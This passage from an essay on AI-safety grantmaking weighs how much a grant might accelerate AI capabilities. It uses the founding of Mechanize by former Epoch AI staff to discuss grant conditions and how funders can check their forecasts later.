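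When AI software improves faster, a given saving accelerates progress by fewer days, because the industry would have made the same gain sooner. But dangerous capabilities are also more likely to arrive before anyone else finds the improvement. With fiftyfold progress and a 50 percent chance that they arrive first, the acceleration comes to 2.2 hours and the grant loses $23,000.

The dollar cost assigned to a day of acceleration depends on whether one thinks faster AI is harmful, which the first section describes as disputed. Someone who welcomes faster AI might set the cost at zero or below, so acceleration would be no reason to refuse the grant. Someone who thinks safety researchers need time more than money would set it well above $3.5 million.

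### Rare, large side effects

The estimate assumes a modest saving, but a few ideas matter far more than the rest. In one study that Epoch AI describes, most of the efficiency gained since an older type of network came from two innovations, and the others added very little. One of the two was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older network in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

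Small experiments are misleading when a method's benefits grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the first gain equals 15 days of progress and the second 220. An academic team could honestly report the small gain without being able to test for the large one.

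A small chance of such a discovery can outweigh everything else in the estimate. If the document-tracing project had a one-in-500 chance of producing a fourfold gain that every leading company adopted, and the same 10 percent chance that dangerous capabilities arrived before others found it, this alone would add an average of 63 minutes. The grant's estimated net benefit would then be only about $36,000. The reviewer should therefore ask an expert how the method might behave at a company's scale, as well as what the team expects to find at its own scale.

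### What a count of days leaves out

The forecast for Anthropic's delay concerns a single training run. Other changes affect progress far more per day of delay. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project expects that if a company always waited 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, and kept doing so while AI took over its research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Each day of waiting would postpone the first milestone by about a day, compared with an hour and a half for each day of delay to pretraining. Reviewers should therefore use a higher estimate for a project that helps AI systems do AI research than for one that makes a single training run cheaper.

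Racing can also make a small speedup matter more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or less than five months of progress. Amodei likewise says that US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). When the gap is this narrow, an idea that saves a company a few weeks could put it in the lead and push its rivals to test less.

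A published method narrows the gap between companies only if it helps some more than others, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out. If every company gains equally, they all move faster but the gaps stay about the same. A method that mainly helps companies with little computing power is more worrying for a race, because it shortens the lead that a careful company might otherwise spend on testing. The reviewer can ask which companies would benefit most, but nobody has a reliable formula for calculating from the answer how many days of lead would be lost.

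Thresholds cause a different problem. Forty-five minutes makes no difference to most events, but it could matter if it brings a system into use just before a safeguard is ready. An average handles this well enough when nobody knows where the thresholds are, because a push half as large is about half as likely to cross one. It works less well when a threshold is known to be close. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-driven research doubles the overall pace of progress, compared with the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company says it "may imminently" do so. Cotra warns that if acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

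Capabilities acceleration could do less harm if AI companies agreed to common limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss (how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training) and other measures. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. An idea that got a company to the limit sooner would then mostly make it wait longer there. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would miss improvements from that stage. Reviewers shouldn't count on such limits until companies adopt them.

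### Estimates that favour the person making them

The biggest weakness of these calculations is that almost anyone can get the answer they want without choosing a number that looks unreasonable on its own. A supporter of the document-tracing tool could reduce the cost of acceleration from $110,000 to $14,000 by halving the three least certain inputs, which are the efficiency gain and the two probabilities. A critic could raise it to $870,000 by doubling them.

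Honest analysts can also disagree widely. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli starts from the same report but accounts for the extra computing power a company would buy once its researchers became more productive, and puts AI's share below half.

Stein-Perlman's team makes numerical estimates whenever it can, but the essay says such estimates are often much worse than intuition for most people. It suggests they compare a new project with ones they already understand. For harm, that might mean asking whether the document-tracing tool would be more useful to a company than three earlier grants the funder knows well. Experts can often answer this even if they have no idea how many minutes any of the four would save.

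A funder that does use numbers can make them harder to manipulate. It should set the yearly pace of progress and the harm it assigns to each day of acceleration once, for all its grants, before anyone favours a particular application. Someone with no stake in the project should estimate the other inputs and give a range for each. The same person should estimate the safety benefit, using the same assumption about how soon others would find the idea. If a supporter then wants to change an input, the file should record the new fact that justifies it.

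## Setting conditions and following up after the grant

A funder that supports a risky project can still attach conditions to the grant and check the results later. The launch of Mechanize, a company started in 2025 by three people from Epoch AI, shows the value and limits of these measures. Epoch AI depended largely on grants from Open Philanthropy, and critics accused the founders of turning safety money into capabilities work.

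### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI systems, aiming to automate all work in the economy. They wanted this to happen as soon as possible because they expected it to make people much richer. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that they valued the potential market at the total earnings of the world's workers, around $60 trillion a year.

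Mechanize builds training environments, each containing a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and a grader that scores attempts at it. An AI developer has its model try the task many times and uses the scores as rewards in training. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, one engineer builds each task in about a week, and most of the effort goes into making the grader fair and hard to cheat. Besiroglu compared the work to making "a very boring video game", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Evaluators need much the same skills to write an automatically graded benchmark, and Epoch was well known for its benchmarks.

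Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." Another X user took the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had contributed directly to capabilities work. Epoch reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some critics read as approval.

Defenders replied that Epoch studied where AI was heading and had never strictly been a safety group, that the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk, and that Open Philanthropy had received the research it paid for. These are good points, but Epoch had also raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, where donors could reasonably assume it shared some of their worries.

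Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, didn't join Mechanize, but he wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development so that people could benefit sooner. He wasn't very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, but he worried about concentration of power and people gradually losing influence. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence on AI risk and had grown more sceptical as he learned more. He stressed that his staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him relied heavily on Epoch's work.

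Sevilla also said that he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit, including older relatives who might die first if progress were slower. He would refuse a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent, though he didn't think anyone faced that choice. Some readers thought a person in his job should give everyone's interests equal weight. Others answered that most people care more about those they love, and that his critics were really objecting to his views on AI. A funder that supported Epoch while he was changing his mind has more reason to care about that change than about his motives.

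### What Mechanize sold, and to whom

Mechanize says it sells environments to "the leading AI labs", which it doesn't name, and that it doesn't train models itself. It began with software engineering. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation from investors including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Patrick Collison of Stripe.

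In August 2026 Google was in talks to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology, in a deal worth over $1.5 billion. Google has since completed a deal, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider story. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly did too. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. The final price isn't clear.

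The dispute resumed in 2026 over Manifund's Falcon Fund, which aims to help start organizations working on AI and animals. To show that Marcus Abramovitch could spot talent, Manifund said he had nudged Erdil to start Mechanize and offered the first investment. A reader objected that nobody should list this as a success in AI safety. Abramovitch denied having nudged Erdil. He said the founders had no trouble raising money, so his investment had only replaced part of someone else's. He also said he had recently given about $450,000 to animal welfare, and would have given less without the investment.

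Austin Chen of Manifund, who had wanted the story included, defended the company. He said that it mostly sold coding environments to Anthropic, which he leaned towards thinking was good, and that most businesses benefit the world. He also dismissed the idea that leaving Epoch was a betrayal.

Abramovitch's defence of his investment makes the grants to Epoch look more important. If Mechanize could easily find investors, it most needed people who knew where models fail, and Epoch's donors had paid three such people to study AI.

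### A promise, a forecast and a harm

The two sides are often answering different questions. Someone can think that Mechanize harms the world and also that its founders broke no promise.

Nobody has publicly shown that Mechanize's founders broke a grant condition. Barnett said that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down, and that as far as he knew, the grant that paid him never mentioned that goal. He also said that Mechanize had its own funding and that he didn't plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's benchmarks, data or tools there. One critic observed that "meaningful" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Another had claimed that the founders basically used Open Philanthropy's money to develop a start-up idea, but later clarified that the funder hadn't knowingly paid for Mechanize. This critic still thought the salaries had probably supported early work on the company,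 but could find no proof.

Other critics argued that people can owe their backers something without a written promise. One compared the founders to a lawyer who spends years learning the trade at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a timber company for a large payout. Barnett thought it absurd that past donors should have a permanent say in his career. The critic agreed that a lifelong duty would be too much but thought a temporary one was reasonable, noting that governments often restrict what officials may do just after leaving office. The critic would probably have cleared Barnett of wrongdoing, but didn't want others to draw broad conclusions from that.

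A funder has better grounds to complain about the timing. Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize launched, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month. During that time they would have worked for a nonprofit that tests AI models while launching a company that sells training material to AI developers.

It is harder to say whether Open Philanthropy could have foreseen the launch. There were plenty of signs by early 2025. For example, the founders had rejected the main arguments about AI risk in long podcasts, and Sevilla had written a post calling it a mistake to slow AI down. But Open Philanthropy had already given Epoch millions of dollars by then. One forum commenter first argued that Sevilla's views had been public all along, then noticed that Sevilla had written the statement in question that same day. A reviewer in 2022 or 2023 would have had much less evidence.

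The reviewer could still have foreseen the general risk. People who are good at finding tasks that models can't do can sell that skill to companies that want models to do them. This risk exists because of the work itself, whatever the staff believe, and a funder could have raised it at each renewal.

As for harm, Mechanize has probably made coding models somewhat better. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, argue that major capability gains now come from putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, and this kind of training needs environments. Developers could have bought them elsewhere. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025) describes the much larger data company Scale AI building them too, along with newer companies that do nothing else. On the other hand, Google was willing to discuss $1.5 billion for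 a deal with a company of about 35 people, which suggests that they are hard to replace. (The sum covers the licence as well as the hiring, so it isn't a price per engineer.)

One investor in Mechanize argued that economically useful AI is less worrying than the "geniuses in a data center" that the big companies want to build. That distinction is weak for Mechanize's first product, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code. Even if Mechanize has clearly sped up AI, people who welcome faster AI will count that in its favour.

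### When a grantee changes its mind

Sevilla stayed at Epoch after his views changed, which raises a separate problem of donor intent. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. A forum commenter asked whether donors would have funded such a long period if they had known that views at Epoch would shift before it ended. If not, the commenter suggested, Epoch might have a duty to return the unspent money or pass it on to another group.

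The commenter compared this to a progressive campaign group becoming moderate, and argued that such a group shouldn't spend progressives' money on its new position. But Epoch's donors had paid for data and forecasts, and kept getting them. A sceptic about AI risk can count computer chips as accurately as anyone else. Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours should refund its donors, since it had switched its focus to AI. If organizations had to refund donors after every change of emphasis, they would find it hard to respond to new evidence.

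Funders can avoid most of this argument by agreeing with grantees in advance on what counts as a change of mission. An agreement might require the grantee to give notice within 30 days if it starts selling to AI developers, drops a project named in the grant, or changes its stated purpose. The funder could then ask for the unspent money back. If a group receives $3 million for 30 months, spends it evenly, and gives notice after 20 months, $1 million is left. The funder might let it keep $300,000 of that so that staff have three months to find other support.

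The agreement shouldn't list changes of opinion as grounds for losing funding. If the director of a forecasting group would lose money by becoming less worried about AI, the director has a reason to stay worried, or at least to say so, and the group's forecasts become less useful to everyone.

### Conditions a funder can attach

The table lists the main options. "Proposal" marks a condition that the funders described earlier don't mention in their public calls and grant pages, though their private agreements may include it.

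| Condition | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent | Use in AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted support, for one project only | Spending the grant on other work | Staff using what they learned elsewhere | Documented: Open Philanthropy's grants for named benchmarks |
| Payment in stages | Further payments after a warning sign | Harm from work already paid for | Partly documented: SFF usually makes a small, quick grant before considering a larger one |
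| Publication review | Release of a dangerous method | Leaks, or discovery by someone else | Proposal; Foresight requires open release |
| Limits on who receives data | A developer training on private test questions | A developer writing its own | Documented: Open Philanthropy's 2025 call required a private set |
| Notice of a change of mission | The funder finding out too late | The change itself | Proposal |
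| Return of unspent money | Paying for work the funder opposes | The loss of money already spent | Proposal |
| Board seat | Decisions that the board controls | Staff leaving, or investors overruling the board | Documented: the 2017 OpenAI grant |

Restricting a grant to one project gives the funder less control than it appears to when the grantee has other income. If a group was going to spend $500,000 of its own money on a benchmark and a funder pays for it instead, the group can spend that $500,000 on anything it likes. The restriction works best when the project would not happen without the grant.

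Paying a grant in stages works only if the funder decides beforehand what would stop the next payment. A factual condition, such as "the team has given the private tasks to a developer", leads to fewer arguments than "satisfactory progress". Staging also can't recover money already paid, as SFF found when it withdrew a grant recommendation after an earlier, faster grant had gone out.

A funder could abuse publication review, for example to hide a result that embarrasses a donor. To help prevent this, the grant agreement could let an outside expert decide whether to delay publication, limit any delay to 60 days, and restrict the review to details that would help someone cause harm. Universities may refuse even these terms, because students need publications to graduate.

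Limits on data should cover departing staff as well as outside companies. On the day the founders announced Mechanize, Epoch could have ended their access to private problems and published a list of anything they were allowed to take. That would have protected Epoch's property and given Barnett better evidence for his denial.

These conditions bind only the organization that signs the agreement, so they would not have stopped the three founders, who left that organization. The most valuable thing they took was their knowledge, which no contract can make them return. A funder could ask a grantee to ban its staff from joining or starting certain companies for a year, but California, where Mechanize is based, generally does not enforce such bans. A ban broad enough to cover Mechanize might also keep people from joining a company's safety team.

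Even a board seat would probably have given the funder only an earlier warning. The funder's strongest remaining tool is refusing the next grant, which it can do without proving that anyone broke a rule. Coefficient Giving has kept funding Epoch since the launch, which makes sense if it values Epoch's research and doesn't hold the organization responsible for what former staff do.

### What conditions cost

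Honest grantees bear most of the cost of grant conditions because they read and follow them. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $300,000, one of which will lead to serious harm, and its conditions use up 5 percent of every grant in staff time and delays. The conditions cost $1.5 million in total. If they have a 50 percent chance of preventing the harm, they are worth having only if the harm would exceed $3 million.

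Suppose the fund attaches the conditions only to the ten grants it judges riskiest, and there is a 60 percent chance that the harmful one is among them. The cost falls to $150,000 and the chance of preventing the harm falls to 30 percent, so the conditions are worth their cost if the harm would exceed $500,000. Reviewers don't have to be very good at spotting risky projects for this policy to be better.

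Short or uncertain funding also makes it hard to hire. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, collapsed in 2022, people in effective altruism discussed how insecure grantees are with only a few months' money, and how much power this gives funders. The commenter who raised the question of refunds acknowledged these problems, but argued that AI changes fast enough to make drift more likely than in areas like malaria work. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee salaries for a year or more and pay in stages only for things like computing power.

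Some people concluded from Mechanize that organizations should hire only those who share their values, but a forecasting group benefits from staff who disagree about AI risk, because they catch one another's mistakes. One critic of the founders made this point too, and accused them of "burning the commons". Researchers had talked freely to Epoch's staff because they didn't expect the staff to use the knowledge to speed up AI, and next time they may say less. That trust is valuable, but a funder that screened out everyone with unpopular views would lose the diversity the critic wants to protect. It makes more sense to restrict access to sensitive material and to ask every senior employee, whatever they believe, to disclose plans for a company before working on it.

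A condition that nobody checks can also do harm by leading the funder to approve a riskier project. Before adding a condition, the funder should name the person who will check it and decide what that person will do if the grantee breaks it. If that person would do nothing, the funder should judge the project as if the condition weren't there.

### Testing the screen afterwards

Most funders can't say whether their screening works. They could find out a good deal by writing down predictions when they approve a grant and checking them later. Since nobody can measure a few hours of acceleration, the predictions should be about events that people can see. For a benchmark project, a reviewer might write:

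| Prediction for the next three years | Chance | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A senior member of the team joins or starts a company that sells training material to AI developers | 10% | Public profiles and a call to the director |
| An AI developer says that it trained on the tasks | 5% | Papers and model documentation |
| The team publishes tasks it promised to keep private | 3% | The team's website |

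If a reviewer had made the first of these predictions about Epoch in 2023, it would have come true. That outcome is ten times as likely if the true chance was 10 percent as if it was 1 percent, but one event can't show whether 10 percent was a good estimate. To test a reviewer's estimates, the funder has to combine many grants. If a reviewer gives each of 20 similar grants a 5 percent chance of some event, it should happen to one of them on average. If it happens to four, the reviewer is almost certainly too optimistic, because four or more would occur less than 2 percent of the time if the estimate were right. If it happens to none, the funder has learned very little, because a correct estimate would still produce that result 36 percent of the time.

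Vague predictions are nearly useless because it is hard to show that they were wrong. When Mechanize launched, one forum commenter found it strange that people expected it to have more than a negligible effect on AI progress, because start-ups usually fail to reach wildly ambitious goals. The commenter could now claim to have been right because Mechanize hasn't automated the economy, but the people who worried could also claim to have been right because it has sold its work to leading developers and attracted a very large offer from Google. If both sides had named a level of sales or a type of customer beforehand, the outcome would have shown which side was wrong.

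The funder should also keep a list of the projects it refused because of possible harm, and check on them after two or three years. Linch followed up on one applicant he had worried about, and a fund that did this routinely would learn much more. Suppose a fund refused 60 projects that it thought each had a 40 percent chance of causing visible harm, and other funders then paid for 15 of them. It should expect about six of the 15 to cause visible harm. If only two do, the fund was probably too cautious, because an accurate forecaster would see two or fewer about 3 percent of the time.

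The fund should rule out other explanations first. The second funder may have picked the safest 15 or added conditions that worked, and some harms may have stayed hidden. The fund can ask the second funder what it changed. It can also ask someone to judge the results of the refused and approved projects together, without knowing which were refused, so that nobody is defending an old decision.

A small fund may need to pool its records with other funders' to get enough cases. Sharing only the predictions and outcomes, without applicants' names, would avoid most of the privacy problems that make it hard to share reasons for refusals. Funders should set the review date and choose the reviewer when they make the grant, because a review is easy to put off once they have moved on to new grants. Open Philanthropy promised reviews of its OpenAI grant but doesn't appear to have published any.
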